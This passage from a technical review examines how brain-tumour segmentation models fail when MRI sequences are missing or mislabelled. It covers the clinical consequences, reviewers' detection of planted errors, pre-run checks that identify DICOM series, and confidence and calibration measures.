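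The low-grade glioma group contained 55 patients with incomplete scans and only 14 with complete ones. DeepMedic's median Dice on the tumour core was 0.82 for the incomplete scans and 0.71 for the complete ones. This difference of 0.11 was not significant, so a real loss of the same size could have gone undetected. At most 19 of all 99 patients with incomplete scans lacked FLAIR, so the study mostly tested the loss of T1 and T2. The nnU-Net results are encouraging, with medians of at least 0.94 for the whole tumour in glioblastoma whether or not an image was missing, but they don't establish that the model performs equally well in both cases.

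### What blanking a clean scan cannot show

Blanking a channel lets testers compare the model's output with and without it in the same patient. But this only works for patients who completed the whole protocol, who may differ from those who didn't. Someone too ill to lie still for 20 minutes may have a larger tumour, more swelling and some blur on the remaining images.

Researchers also blank channels late, after the software has aligned the images. Pemberton and colleagues' software aligned the other three images to T1ce, so a patient without T1ce would need a different procedure, which might align the images less well. If researchers delete T1ce from a finished benchmark case, the other three images are still aligned to it. A more realistic test removes the file before any processing and then runs the entire program.

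A model may score higher against the benchmark's reference outlines than it would against an outline an expert drew from scratch. Ruffle and colleagues report that the BraTS 2021 organisers used a group of earlier top-ranking networks to produce first drafts, which specialists then corrected. Those networks had all four images. A high score can therefore partly reflect the model's tendency to draw outlines as similar networks do.

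Ruffle and colleagues had the same difficulty with their 50 London patients. They judged that their four-image model divided the tumour into tissues better than their own semi-automated outlines did, so they used its output, checked and corrected where necessary, as the reference for the other models. Scores against such a reference measure how closely a model with fewer images matches the four-image model, so a mistake that both models make may not lower the score.

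Testing on patients who really lack an image avoids some of these problems but creates others. If FLAIR is missing, nobody can measure how well the model would have done with it. The expert also has to draw the reference without it, perhaps from T2. If the model and the expert both miss oedema that only FLAIR would have shown, the model still gets a high score. Blanked scans avoid this because the expert drew the reference using all the images.

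The two tests therefore work best together, on patients from the same hospital. Blanking a channel in complete scans measures the effect of losing that channel. Testing on patients whose scans really lack the channel shows whether the program still works when the loss comes with other differences. If the scores differ, the cause may be the patients, the processing or the reference outlines, and someone has to inspect the cases to find out which.

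Degraded images need a separate test because researchers may remove the worst scans before testing, even from ordinary hospital data. Pemberton and colleagues, for example, excluded seven scans for poor quality and five for severe alignment errors. Such scans would show how a model performs when a channel is present but contains a bad image.

Liao and colleagues' driving experiments suggest that blanking sensors is a poor substitute for testing with noisy ones. The experiments compared the two conditions using mean intersection over union, which also runs from 0 to 1. CMNeXt and GeminiFusion both scored about 0.67 on clean, complete data. When sensors were missing, their plain averages were 0.379 and 0.371. At the lowest noise level, CMNeXt scored 0.352 and GeminiFusion only 0.055.

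The noise affected several sensors at once and the test used driving scenes, so the size of the effect won't carry over to MRI. An equivalent test for MRI would add motion, cut off part of the head, shift one image against the others or put the wrong sequence in an input channel, one fault at a time and at several levels of severity. Simulated faults can differ from real ones, so the test should also include some scans that radiologists rejected or had to repeat. If the hospital kept both the spoiled scan and its repeat, the test can compare a bad and a good version of the same image, taken from the same patient on the same day.

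## What harm can follow, and would a clinician notice by eye?

A wrong outline harms a patient only if someone acts on it. Doctors mainly use outlines to judge whether treatment is working, to aim radiotherapy and to plan surgery. These uses depend on different parts of the tumour, so an outline that misses the oedema can be harmless for one use and serious for another.

### A tumour that shrinks only on paper

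Suppose a patient's tumour is 100 mL in both January and April. The January scan includes FLAIR, and a standard model measures the volume correctly. The April scan has no FLAIR, so the software fills the channel with zeros. In the Munich test, the model's mean error under those conditions was −45.6 mL. An error of that size would give a measurement of about 54 mL, so the unchanged tumour would appear to have shrunk by 46%.

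Glioma trials classify such changes with the Response Assessment in Neuro-Oncology (RANO) criteria, which Wen, van den Bent and colleagues (2023) updated in *RANO 2.0*. A fall in tumour volume of at least 65% is a partial response, and a rise of at least 40% from the smallest earlier measurement is progression. A guide for radiologists by Sakata, Fushimi and colleagues (2025), also titled *RANO 2.0*, lists a fall of 40 to 65% as a minor response for tumours that do not take up contrast.

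The table applies the same error to four tumours that never change. FLAIR is missing in April and back in July.

| True volume | Measured in April | Category in April | Change from April to July | Category in July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mL | 14 mL (−76%) | Partial response | +317% | Progression |
| 100 mL | 54 mL (−46%) | Minor response | +84% | Progression |
| 150 mL | 104 mL (−30%) | Stable | +44% | Progression |
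| 200 mL | 154 mL (−23%) | Stable | +30% | Stable |

The April result for the 150 mL tumour looks unremarkable, and problems begin only when the complete protocol is used again. Real errors would vary between tumours, probably growing with the amount of oedema. In the Munich test, they varied widely between patients.

A response needs a confirming scan at least four weeks later. If that scan also lacks FLAIR, the model will repeat the error and appear to confirm a response that never happened. Progression of a non-enhancing tumour needs no confirming scan, so the false progression in July could be accepted immediately. A doctor might then stop a drug that was working. The patient might also wrongly qualify for a trial of treatments for recurrent tumours, since entry depends on the same 40% threshold.

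The error can also hide real growth. If the tumour had grown from 100 to 145 mL by April, which is progression, the model would have measured about 99 mL.

Wen and colleagues call for the same imaging protocol at every time point, which should rule out comparing these two scans. They also keep two-dimensional measurements as the main method, make volumes optional, and consider the patient's condition and steroid dose. A false volume is therefore more dangerous in a clinic that follows patients by automatically measured volumes without these safeguards.

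### When oedema and non-enhancing tumour count

The 46 mL error comes from patients with glioblastoma, and it would not change the formal category for most of them. Under RANO 2.0, doctors judge the most common kind of glioblastoma, which has no IDH mutation, by its enhancing part alone. In the Munich test, the standard model still outlined that part well without FLAIR.

The criteria changed after a study of 526 patients with newly diagnosed glioblastoma and 580 with recurrent glioblastoma, in which measuring non-enhancing growth did not make progression a better predictor of survival. Such growth is also hard to identify, because radiation, surgery and changes in steroid dose can alter the T2 and FLAIR images. *Efficacy Endpoint Standardization in Adult Primary CNS Tumor Trials* likewise describes non-enhancing progression alone as generally no longer sufficient in this group.

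One exception is treatment with drugs such as bevacizumab, which make tumour vessels less leaky. Enhancement can fade within one or two days of a dose, even if the tumour has not shrunk. Sakata and colleagues describe a 75-year-old man whose enhancement disappeared within a month of starting bevacizumab while the abnormal area on FLAIR grew. A standard model with an empty FLAIR channel would probably miss much of that growth, so both the enhancing volume and the whole-tumour volume would make the drug appear to be working.

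Non-enhancing tumour also counts in IDH-mutant gliomas, many of which enhance little or not at all, and in the uncommon glioblastomas that do not enhance. Doctors measure these tumours on T2 or FLAIR, so the January-to-April example applies most directly to them. But the Munich team did not test such a group, so the error may be larger or smaller than 46 mL. Doctors can measure both parts of a tumour that has enhancing and non-enhancing areas. Those criteria exclude the oedema around the tumour, whereas the BraTS whole-tumour outline includes it.

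Without T1ce, standard networks lost nearly all their accuracy on enhancing tumour, the region that doctors measure in glioblastoma. A model that marks no enhancing tumour could make a treated patient appear to have none left, which is one condition for a complete response. A radiologist would probably notice if no contrast had been given. The mistake is easier to miss when the radiologist has seen the T1ce image but the software failed to find it.

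Plain T1 helps to distinguish blood from enhancement. Sakata and colleagues describe a 72-year-old man who had a bright spot on T1ce beside his surgical cavity. The spot was a small collection of blood between the folds of the brain, and it later disappeared. A model that marked it as enhancing tumour could have led to a false finding of a new lesion, and therefore of progression.

### Radiotherapy and surgery

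Radiotherapy planning can depend on oedema even in glioblastoma. If the clinical target volume leaves it out, the plan may underdose brain tissue that the tumour has invaded. A clinic that draws its target as the enhancing tumour plus a fixed margin would be less affected than one that includes all the oedema. If the model instead marks normal fluid as oedema, the plan may irradiate healthy brain.

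The dose report may not reveal an error in the outline, because the planning software calculates the report from that same outline. Court, Douglas and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* by deliberately giving an automated planning program margins that were too small for prostate plans. The plans met their coverage goals on the program's own targets, but on the correct prostate target, the median dose covering 98% of the volume fell from 59.0 to 56.2 Gy (gray, the unit of radiation dose), below the required 57 Gy.

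Errors in the target outline can affect survival as well as the treatment plan. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes differences between people's target outlines as the main planning uncertainty for most tumour sites, and *A clinical evaluation of the performance of five commercial artificial intelligence contouring systems* cites research linking poor outlines to worse disease control and more side effects. If a clinic uses one plan for the whole course, an area that gets too little dose because of an outlining error gets too little at every session.

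For surgery, the effect depends on how much tissue the surgeon intends to remove. Surgeons usually aim to remove as much of the enhancing tumour as is safe, so an error in that region matters most. Some also remove abnormal tissue visible on FLAIR beyond the enhancing edge, and an outline without oedema would be too small for them. Wong, Sarikaya and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence is Not Reliability* that tumour left at the margin can regrow soon after surgery. They also warn that errors in the enhancing region carry over into later judgements of treatment response.

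### Incomplete scans in trials and registries

In a clinic, someone will probably look at the outline, but a research project may run the same software on thousands of old scans and keep only the volumes. If one hospital has FLAIR and another does not, the second hospital's tumours will appear smaller in the data. If the two hospitals also treat patients differently, researchers may attribute the difference in volume to treatment.

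Researchers can avoid this by excluding incomplete scans, but the patients they lose include people who could not have contrast or lie still. The patients who remain in the study may therefore be healthier, on average, than those the clinic treats.

Excluding patients with missing scans can also change which disease most patients in a study have. At one hospital in Pemberton and colleagues' collection, glioblastoma made up 34% of the patients with either glioblastoma or low-grade glioma. Nearly every patient with low-grade glioma lacked both T1 and T2, so removing everyone without T1 or T2 would raise glioblastoma's share to at least 91%.

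Keeping the incomplete scans and running a standard model on them creates another bias. Suppose the sickest patients have the largest tumours and the shortest scans. The model would record many of those large tumours as small, and researchers would underestimate how strongly tumour size affects survival. Ruffle and colleagues argue that predicting outcomes for individual patients requires large, fully inclusive datasets from routine care. For that purpose, using a model that works on incomplete scans is better than excluding the patients or accepting false tumour volumes.

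### What the failure looks like on screen

Öchsner and colleagues published example cases in which the standard model, run without FLAIR, left oedema out of its outline. A reader who checks such an outline on T1ce will see it follow the bright rim closely and may conclude that it is right. The error is visible on T2, where bright oedema continues outside the outline.

The other rows in this table are inferences from the accuracy losses and from how networks use each channel.

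| Problem | Likely error | What a reader might see |
|---|---|---|
| FLAIR missing | Oedema left out | The outline stays near the core and stops short of a bright area on T2 |
| T1ce missing | Enhancing tumour left out or guessed | No enhancing label in a tumour that enhanced before, or a label with no contrast image to support it |
| T1 missing | Blood marked as enhancing tumour | An enhancing label on a spot that could be blood, especially after surgery |
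| T2 missing | Uncertain, perhaps some oedema left out | The outline stops short of a bright area on FLAIR |
| T2 in the FLAIR slot | Normal fluid marked as oedema | The outline spreads into the fluid-filled ventricles |

None of these signs proves that a channel was missing, because models can make the same errors on complete scans. The T2 check is weakest near the ventricles, where oedema and normal fluid are hard to tell apart without FLAIR.

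A clinician may accept a wrong outline because it can be smooth and anatomically plausible, and some tumours do have little oedema. The clinician may not know which images the model received, particularly if FLAIR is in the hospital archive but never reached it. Someone who has approved hundreds of good outlines also has little reason to suspect the next one. Temple and Rowbottom, in *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, found extremely few gross failures in outlines of head and neck organs. They suggest that, with good enough quality checks, experts may soon not need to inspect every outline.

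### Do reviewers catch planted errors?

The closest experiments come from radiotherapy, where staff review automatic outlines and plans before treatment. None tested radiologists reading brain MRI or used an outline with errors caused by a missing channel.

Nealon, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, planted errors in the Radiation Planning Assistant program. They told reviewers they were testing how easy the program was to use and did not mention errors. In the outline test, they deleted ten slices from one treatment target and one whole side from another. The first of four physicists found half of the errors. The team then discovered a display bug and restarted with five patients and only the missing-slice error, which every physicist missed. The team had expected the program's warnings about large edits to make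 such errors easier to find.

The test was very small, and the physicists said they were not used to being responsible for reviewing outlines. They also found the report, which showed every slice, overwhelmingly long. An oncologist or radiologist might do better, but a gap of ten slices is a cruder error than a smooth outline that omits the oedema.

The same study had better results when reviewers checked the input. Five radiation therapists each reviewed 15 CT scans, three of which had errors such as part of the body being cut off. They answered six yes-or-no questions about each scan, on topics such as image quality and coverage. Four therapists caught all three errors. The fifth pointed out the errors aloud but was distracted and approved every scan anyway.

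Court and colleagues asked five physicists to review 20 automated prostate plans, five of which contained planted errors. The physicists found 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. They did much worse on treatment margins that were too small. Two physicists did not comment on margins and missed every margin error. The other three caught them all but also flagged many correct plans, leaving only 13%, 31% and 63% of the correct cases alone. Neither labelling the non-standard margins in the structure names nor adding a reference outline solved the problem.

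A wrong margin, like missing oedema, produces a neat shape of the wrong size. A reviewer can check the number in a prescription against a document, but to judge a margin, the physicists had to measure a three-dimensional shape or recreate it in other software, which produced slightly different shapes even for correct plans.

Doctors also miss errors when they review plans as a group. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds*, Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly (2020) inserted faulty plans into the weekly meetings where radiation oncologists check one another's work. The doctors detected 55% of the plans with clinically significant problems. The study covered treatment plans in general, so the figure is not a detection rate for outlines.

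### Noticing an error but correcting too little of it

A reviewer who spots an error still has to correct it. Guberina, Khouya and colleagues (2026) studied this correction step in *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians in the online adaptive radiotherapy* of bladder cancer. In this treatment, staff take new scans around each session, and software transfers the target outline from one scan to the next. The team chose 13 sections of outline where two programs disagreed by more than 5 mm and used nearby landmarks, such as bone, to establish the correct position.

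Thirteen physicians corrected both versions without knowing which program had drawn each one, and they had the original scan beside the new one. In 151 of the 169 resulting pairs of corrected outlines (89%), the version that started out worse was still worse after correction. The physicians did respond to the larger errors, making bigger changes to the worse version in 119 pairs, but they usually corrected too little.

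After physicians corrected the outlines, about 70% of the original error remained on average. The most effective physician left 43%, while another left essentially all of it. Physicians with at least two years' experience left about 12 to 13 percentage points less than the least experienced group. Combining everyone's corrections into a consensus outline still left about 62% of the error. Several reviewers who start from the same wrong outline are therefore not independent checks on it.

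Wider safety margins reduced the effect on dose. With a 3 mm margin, 38% of the test areas received an effective dose below 95% before correction and 23% after it. With a 7 mm margin, 8% did after correction. The areas were small, and the team had chosen places where the programs disagreed strongly. The bladder target also does not always follow a visible edge, but oedema is often easy to see on T2, so a brain specialist who noticed it was missing might correct more of the error.

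Reviewers who edit the same automatic outline tend to agree, which can be mistaken for accuracy. In *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025) had two oncologists outline the prostate and nearby organs in 15 patients, first by hand and later by editing automatic outlines. The Dice score between the two oncologists' prostate outlines rose from 0.78 to 0.89. But judged against a reference drawn by a panel of three experts, the edited outlines of the prostate and rectum were generally no more accurate than the manual ones.

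Arjmandi and colleagues suspect automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer too readily. Part of the higher agreement comes from starting with the same shape. In this case, the different outlines led to no clinically significant differences in dose after replanning.

*Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool* found no sign of bias. Four oncologists judged manual and edited automatic outlines of 96 pelvic structures. They accepted both versions of 81 structures, neither version of three, only the edited version of eight and only the manual version of four. The difference between eight and four was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). Because the verdicts differed for only 12 structures, the study could easily have missed a moderate bias. Most of its outlines were also acceptable, so it provides little evidence about how people handle a gross failure.

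### What made review work better

A clearer display helped reviewers find errors in Nealon and colleagues' study. Four trainee oncologists found 75% of the errors planted in a prescription form, and several complained that the crowded layout made mistakes easy to overlook. After a redesign, five new trainees found all of them. The groups were tiny, but the redesign addressed the exact place where reviewers had missed errors.

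A formal review process may help too. In a survey reported in *Physician review of image registration and normal structure delineation*, only 19% of respondents said their clinic had a formal process for doctors to review outlines of healthy organs. Of these respondents, 35% reported that their clinics caught serious outline errors before treatment began, compared with 16% of the others. These figures are self-reported, and clinics with a formal process may differ in other ways. Talcott and colleagues suggest shorter review meetings and routinely inserting faulty plans, so that reviewers keep expecting to find errors.

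For brain scans, the equivalent would be to list the model's input images beside its outline and ask the reviewer a specific question, such as whether the outline reaches the edge of the bright area on T2. A hospital could test this by mixing in outlines the model made with FLAIR blanked. It should hide FLAIR from the reviewers in those cases, because a reviewer who can see FLAIR has a much easier task than one whose patient never had it.

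## Can a missing or wrong image be caught before the model runs?

Software can check the images before the model runs, and so catch a problem before the model produces a plausible outline that could mislead someone. The check only has to confirm that all the required images are present and usable. But the software must first identify which image each file contains, and hospitals label their files inconsistently.

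### How a program finds its images

Scanners save images as DICOM files. Each file has a header with fields that record the patient, the scanner and its settings. The files from one scan make up a series. Reid, Gebre and colleagues (2026) report in *Automatic Classification of Head MR Series* that a single exam can contain up to about 40 series, including images that software has calculated from other images. A glioma program has to select four of these series.

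The simplest way to select a series is to search its description, a free-text field in the header. MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging AI, includes a component for this. A developer lists conditions, such as a word in the description or a range of slice thickness, and by default the component returns the first series that meets them. It may therefore return a blurred FLAIR scan instead of the repeat scan. A sample rule in Siemens Healthineers' *data selection rules* looks for a series described as "MPRAGE", a common type of T1 scan. A hospital that uses another name would have to rewrite the rule.

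In *MR-Class*, Salome, Sforazzini and colleagues (2023) labelled the images in three collections of high-grade glioma scans by eye and compared their labels with the descriptions in the headers. The collections contained 2,704 different descriptions, and between 10.6% and 11.4% of the entries were misleading or too vague to identify the image. Some gave only the slice direction, such as "axial", while others had typing errors or were empty.

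Those percentages are per image. In the TCGA glioblastoma collection, the error rates were 13.4% for T1, 9.9% for T1ce, 10.3% for T2 and 8.2% for FLAIR. If the errors were independent, 36% of patients would have at least one bad description among the four. The true share is probably lower, because a scanner or technologist tends to repeat the same error.

Other header fields can be wrong too. *Automated Classification of Body MRI Sequence Type Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Helm, Mathai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a scan with "MRI Brain" in one field and "MRI Abdomen" in another. The scanner fills in default values, and busy staff correct only the fields they need.

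A keyword search is safer if it leaves a series unlabelled when no keyword fits. *Sequence-Type Classification of Brain MRI for Acute Stroke* (Na, Ko and colleagues, 2023) describes a search that does this and also handles descriptions with two keywords. For example, it counts "T1-FLAIR" as a T1 scan, whereas a plain search for "FLAIR" would wrongly return that scan. Its labels were 99.5% correct, but 12.9% of the series from a Seoul hospital and 11% of those from a trial at eight centres got no label. A program that treated unlabelled series as missing would reject many complete exams.

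### Scanner settings, and why they miss contrast

The scanner also records its settings in the header. The echo time, which is the delay before the scanner records the signal, is short for T1 images and long for T2 images. FLAIR adds another delay, the inversion time, which cancels the signal from fluid.

Manufacturers record these settings differently, so fixed rules soon become complicated. Reid and colleagues instead trained a classifier on 80% of a set of 4,060 labelled head and spine series. It identified 807 of the other 812 correctly (99.4%). All five errors were on series from outside the protocols of the two Alzheimer's research projects that use the classifier, so routine hospital scans may be harder to classify. Na and colleagues used settings to label the series that their keywords had missed, and labelled 98.5% of them correctly in the hospital data.

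Scanner settings are much less useful for telling T1 from T1ce, because they may be identical before and after the injection. Kujawa, Fernández‑Patón and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline* that staff often leave the header's contrast-agent field empty. They built a chain of five classifiers, four of which use header fields, while the one for contrast is a neural network that examines the middle slice of each T1 series. Their data were 18,181 series from 703 children with neuroblastic tumours, scanned in several European countries.

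| Classifier | What it decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Others | Whether the series is a usable T1, T2 or DWI image | 0.958 |
| Weighting | Whether it is T1, T2 or DWI | 0.994 |
| Fat suppression | Whether the scanner suppressed the signal from fat | 0.959 |
| Contrast | Whether a T1 image shows contrast agent | 0.841 |
| Family | Which scanning technique produced it | 0.984 |
| Whole chain, without Family | The complete label | 0.853 |

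Errors carry forward from one classifier to the next, which is why the whole chain scores well below most of its parts.

The contrast classifier is weaker than its score of 0.841 makes it look. About 77% of the T1 series had contrast, so a program that labelled every series "contrast" would score 0.77. In the team's results table, the chain labelled 149 of the 444 plain T1 series (34%) as contrast-enhanced and 127 of the 1,456 enhanced series (9%) as plain. For a glioma program, mistaking plain T1 for T1ce is the more dangerous error, because the scans of a patient who never had contrast could then pass as a complete set.

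These scans covered many parts of the body, and a single middle slice may contain no enhancing tissue. The problem seems smaller in the adult brain, where Salome and colleagues' network told T1 from T1ce with 97.7% accuracy in validation.

### Classifiers that can answer "unknown"

An ordinary image classifier has to assign every image to one of the types it learned, so if an exam has no FLAIR, the classifier may label some other image as FLAIR. Salome and colleagues designed MR-Class to avoid this. Five networks each detect one type of image, and a sixth separates T1 from T1ce. A network accepts an image only if its probability reaches 0.95, and an image that no network accepts is labeled unknown. When the team trained and tested on known types only, this design was slightly less accurate than an ordinary classifier (98.1% against 98.6%).

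MR-Class was trained on 20,101 images from Heidelberg University Hospital. It was 96.7% accurate on other patients from the same hospital and 94.4% accurate on the TCGA scans, which came from elsewhere. Many of the TCGA errors were usable images that it labelled unknown, including 8.65% of the T2 images. This kind of error stops the program unnecessarily, which is much safer than running it on the wrong image.

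Of the 620 errors across both tests, 273 involved blurring or other artefacts and 69 involved corrupted files, so some of these images were unfit for use. In another 76, MR-Class labelled diffusion images as T2. It had no diffusion category apart from ADC, and the 0.95 threshold did not reject these images. A segmentation program would have used them as its T2 input without warning.

In another 122 errors, the brain's ventricles had an altered shape or position. Salome and colleagues suspect that tumours near the ventricles cause the networks to misclassify images, although the tumours they measured in misclassified images were farther from the centre of the brain (a median of 66 voxels, against 46). If large tumours do cause errors, an input check would reject images from some of the sickest patients more often than images from others.

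A classifier's accuracy at one hospital does not reliably predict its accuracy at another. Kujawa and colleagues took their test series from the same collection as their training series, so they did not test the chain at an outside hospital. They cite a body MRI classifier that had an accuracy of 0.994 but an F1 score, which combines missed and false detections, of only 0.865 across scanner manufacturers. *Revisiting Integration of Image and Metadata for DICOM Series Classification* (2026) tested a liver MRI classifier on scans from another institution. The classifier still recognised T2 and diffusion images well, but its accuracy on Dixon opposed-phase images, a kind of T1 image, fell from 97.6% to 74.1%. A hospital should therefore test a classifier on its own scans before relying on it.

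Salome and colleagues suggest comparing the label based on the header's scan settings with the image classifier's label and asking a person to settle any mismatch. If the settings give the wrong label for 0.6% of series, the classifier mislabels 4%, and the errors are independent, the two labels would disagree on about 5% of series and both be wrong on about 0.02%. The comparison helps much less with telling T1 from T1ce, because their settings may be identical.

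*Metadata-Aligned 3D MRI Representations for Contrast Understanding and Quality Control* (2025) describes a single model that compares an image with its header. The model converts each into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and header belong together. A large difference between the lists suggests that header fields are missing or corrupted.

### Coverage, alignment and image quality

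A correctly identified FLAIR can still be useless if it is blurred or cut off. The stroke platform that Brzus and colleagues built checks for both. It identifies the series from header fields, prefers the horizontal (axial) slices standard in stroke imaging, and confirms that the scan covers the whole brain. If the ADC map is missing, the platform calculates it when the exam contains enough diffusion data.

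A network then outlines the brain in each image, and the platform discards images whose brain outline differs too much from the others. A tool called MIQA scores the images for coverage, artefacts and motion, and the platform uses the best version of each sequence. The platform continues only if it has DWI, ADC and at least one of T1, T2 or FLAIR.

Selecting and preparing the images took about 30 seconds per patient. All 160 test patients had an adequate set of images, so the test doesn't show whether the platform would reject an exam without one. It also doesn't measure how many spoiled images MIQA would let through.

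Simpler coverage rules can miss incomplete scans. *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data*, a Scottish project, excluded series with an image volume below 5 litres because they were too small to contain a full brain. That volume includes the air around the head. If each slice measures 24 by 24 cm, a 5-litre stack is only 8.7 cm high, so a scan that missed the top of the head could pass.

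Comparing brain outlines can also reveal misalignment, but only if it is large. Two spheres of 7 cm radius, each about the volume of a brain, still have a Dice of about 0.95 when one is shifted by 5 mm. Brzus and colleagues' brain outlines had an average Dice of 0.98 against their references, so a shift of 1 or 2 mm would be indistinguishable from ordinary error in the outlines.

The quality score needs a cut-off, and a strict one would reject many images. In the one-week Seattle count, 16% of sequences had moderate or severe motion artefacts. If these occurred at random, rejecting them all would leave about half of patients without a full set of four images. The real proportion would be lower, because motion tends to spoil several sequences in the same patient. A hospital could set the cut-off by adding motion to good scans and finding the score at which the segmentation model's Dice begins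 to fall.

### A minimum input check, step by step

The procedure below combines steps from these systems. None of their studies tested the whole sequence or counted how many bad outlines it would prevent.

1. Identify every series from both the scanner settings and the image. Accept a label only if the two agree, and send disagreements to a person.
2. Confirm that the exam contains every sequence the model requires. If it has several versions of one sequence, keep them all for now.
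3. Check that no image is blank by measuring how much the brightness varies inside the head. A search for any non-zero voxel would pass the nearly empty images from the Edinburgh test.
4. Check that no slices are missing and that each scan covers the whole brain.
5. Align the images and compare their brain outlines.
6. Score each image for motion and other artefacts, reject those below the cut-off, and keep the best version of each sequence.
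7. Stack the images and confirm that each one is in the right slot.
8. If any check fails, stop or switch to a model trained for the images that passed. Do not fill the slot and run the standard model.
9. Print on the report which series the model used, which ones the check rejected and which model ran, with a small picture of each input.

The slot check is needed because conversion to NIfTI strips the header, and a program that found all four images could still stack them in the wrong order. Helm and colleagues trained an image classifier on BraTS scans, which have already been aligned and skull-stripped, and it was 97.8% accurate. At that rate, about 8% of correct stacks would trigger a false alarm if the errors were independent. A person would have to review these alarms unless the classifier improved.

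A program that could only stop when it found a missing or wrong image would be of limited use in some hospitals. It would have produced no outline for more than half of Eijgelaar and colleagues' patients.

Checking the pictures on the report is easier for a clinician than judging the outline. Reviewers in Nealon and colleagues' experiment were much better at judging input scans than outlines.

### What commercial products do

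There is little public information about how commercial products handle a missing image, and most of it comes from summaries that manufacturers submit to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

NS-HGlio, which the FDA cleared in September 2022, is the product most like the research models. It outlines high-grade gliomas from T1, T1ce, T2 and FLAIR. Innolitics' online copy of the FDA summary for a rival product, *i2Contour*, describes NS-HGlio as requiring all four series for a single model. NS-HGlio's own summary, also hosted by Innolitics, doesn't explain whether the program stops, gives a warning or fills the gap when a series is missing. The manufacturer tested the program on 132 MRIs from 33 people, four each, so the test probably included only complete sets.

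The rival product, i2Contour, avoids empty slots by using one model to outline the tumour on T1ce and a separate model to outline it on FLAIR. If FLAIR is missing, a doctor can see that there is no FLAIR outline. Either model could still receive a blurred or mislabelled image. In a test on 46 MRIs, the mean Dice scores were 0.95 on T1ce and 0.92 on FLAIR.

Several other brain products check their input. GBrain MRI, which measures bright areas on FLAIR and T1ce, automatically verifies the scan protocol, according to its FDA (2025) summary. The program has no user interface and reports errors either in its output or in the system's log files. Radiologists rarely read log files, so if an error were recorded only there, they would just see that no result had arrived. According to summaries hosted by Innolitics, SwiftSight-Brain verifies the protocol and checks tissue contrast, and icobrain detects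 the type of scan before segmenting it.

Some software shows an error message when it rejects an unsuitable scan, so the failure isn't silent. Omniscient's *Quicktome Help Messages* includes a message for studies that don't follow the company's MRI protocols, with advice to ask the MRI staff to check the settings. OHSU's *MR MS Brain WWO Neuro Protocol*, a guide for staff at a hospital in Oregon, covers the errors "Unsupported MR Sequence" and "Series is missing slices". For an unsupported sequence, staff delete the wrong series and send the right one, which takes time.

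However, software that requires a specific scan protocol won't necessarily reject scans that deviate from it. CorTechs Labs' *NeuroQuant Scanner Parameters* (2021) requires specified protocols for the company's brain-measurement software, but also warns that deviations can reduce output quality and that noise or motion may affect the results. These warnings imply that the software still produces results from some unsuitable scans.

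### Failures that pass the check

Some faulty inputs will pass every check. If the contrast injection failed, the header may still label the image as T1ce, and an image classifier may not detect the failure, because some tumours don't enhance even when the injection works. Images that are slightly misaligned, or blurred but still just above the quality cut-off, will also pass.

A model can also fail on good images, as a leading model did on the complete scans in Piffer and colleagues' study of children. An input check can't predict such failures, so detecting them requires checking the model's output.

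## Does the model's own confidence reveal the failure?

A segmentation network first calculates a probability for every voxel. In the simplest case, it then outlines the voxels with a tumour probability above 0.5. The outline doesn't show these probabilities, so a voxel at 0.51 looks the same as one at 0.99. If the probabilities moved towards 0.5 whenever a missing channel caused an error, software could use them to warn the clinician.

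A voxel's confidence is the probability of the label that the network chose. If the tumour probability is 0.07, the network labels the voxel healthy with a confidence of 0.93. Entropy expresses the same information as an amount of doubt. For a tumour probability p, it is:

entropy = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

Entropy is highest, at 0.69, when the predicted tumour probability p is 0.5. It falls to 0.33 when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and to 0.06 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. A voxel that the network classifies as healthy with high confidence therefore has the same low entropy as one that it classifies as tumour with equal confidence.

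### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among voxels with a confidence of 0.8, about 80% should have the correct label. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts voxels into bins by confidence and compares confidence with accuracy in each bin:

ECE = sum over all bins of (voxels in the bin ÷ all voxels) × |accuracy − average confidence|

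Here is an example with 1,000 voxels in two bins:

| Bin | Voxels | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower confidence | 400 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Higher confidence | 600 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.13, or 13 percentage points. Accurate models can still have a high ECE. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that calibration can get worse even as a network makes fewer errors.

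The result also depends on which voxels the researchers count. In the brain scans that Wong and colleagues used, 98.5% of voxels had a tumour probability below 0.05. If a model's confidence were off by 40 percentage points on the remaining 1.5% and perfectly calibrated everywhere else, its ECE over the whole scan would be only 0.6 percentage points. Studies of tumour segmentation therefore usually leave out most of the healthy background.

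A low ECE doesn't guarantee that a model's confidence will help reveal its errors. A model that gave every voxel a confidence of 0.8 and was right 80% of the time would have an ECE of zero, but its confidence would be the same for correct and incorrect voxels. A model with a high ECE might still provide a useful warning. If its confidence fell from 0.99 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.50, its confidence would still be far too high, but software could detect the drop.

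### Running the model several times

The probabilities from a single run may not show how easily the segmentation could have been different. Researchers therefore often produce several segmentations of the same scan and measure how much they differ.

Monte Carlo dropout does this with one network. Ordinary dropout switches off random parts of a network's internal layers during training. It is separate from modality dropout, which blanks whole input channels. Monte Carlo dropout keeps the random switching on when the network is in use:

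1. Run the same scan through the network many times, with different internal parts switched off each time.
2. Average the tumour probabilities for each voxel.
3. Calculate the entropy of that average.

An ensemble uses several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Each network processes the scan once, and the software averages their probabilities. An ensemble takes more computing time because every network has to be trained.

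Generative models, such as the diffusion model in *Volumetric Latent Diffusion for Brain Tumour Segmentation with Missing Modalities*, can draw several outlines from different random noise. The software then calculates the variance at each voxel. With five outlines, for example, the variance is zero if all five include the voxel and 0.24 if only three do.

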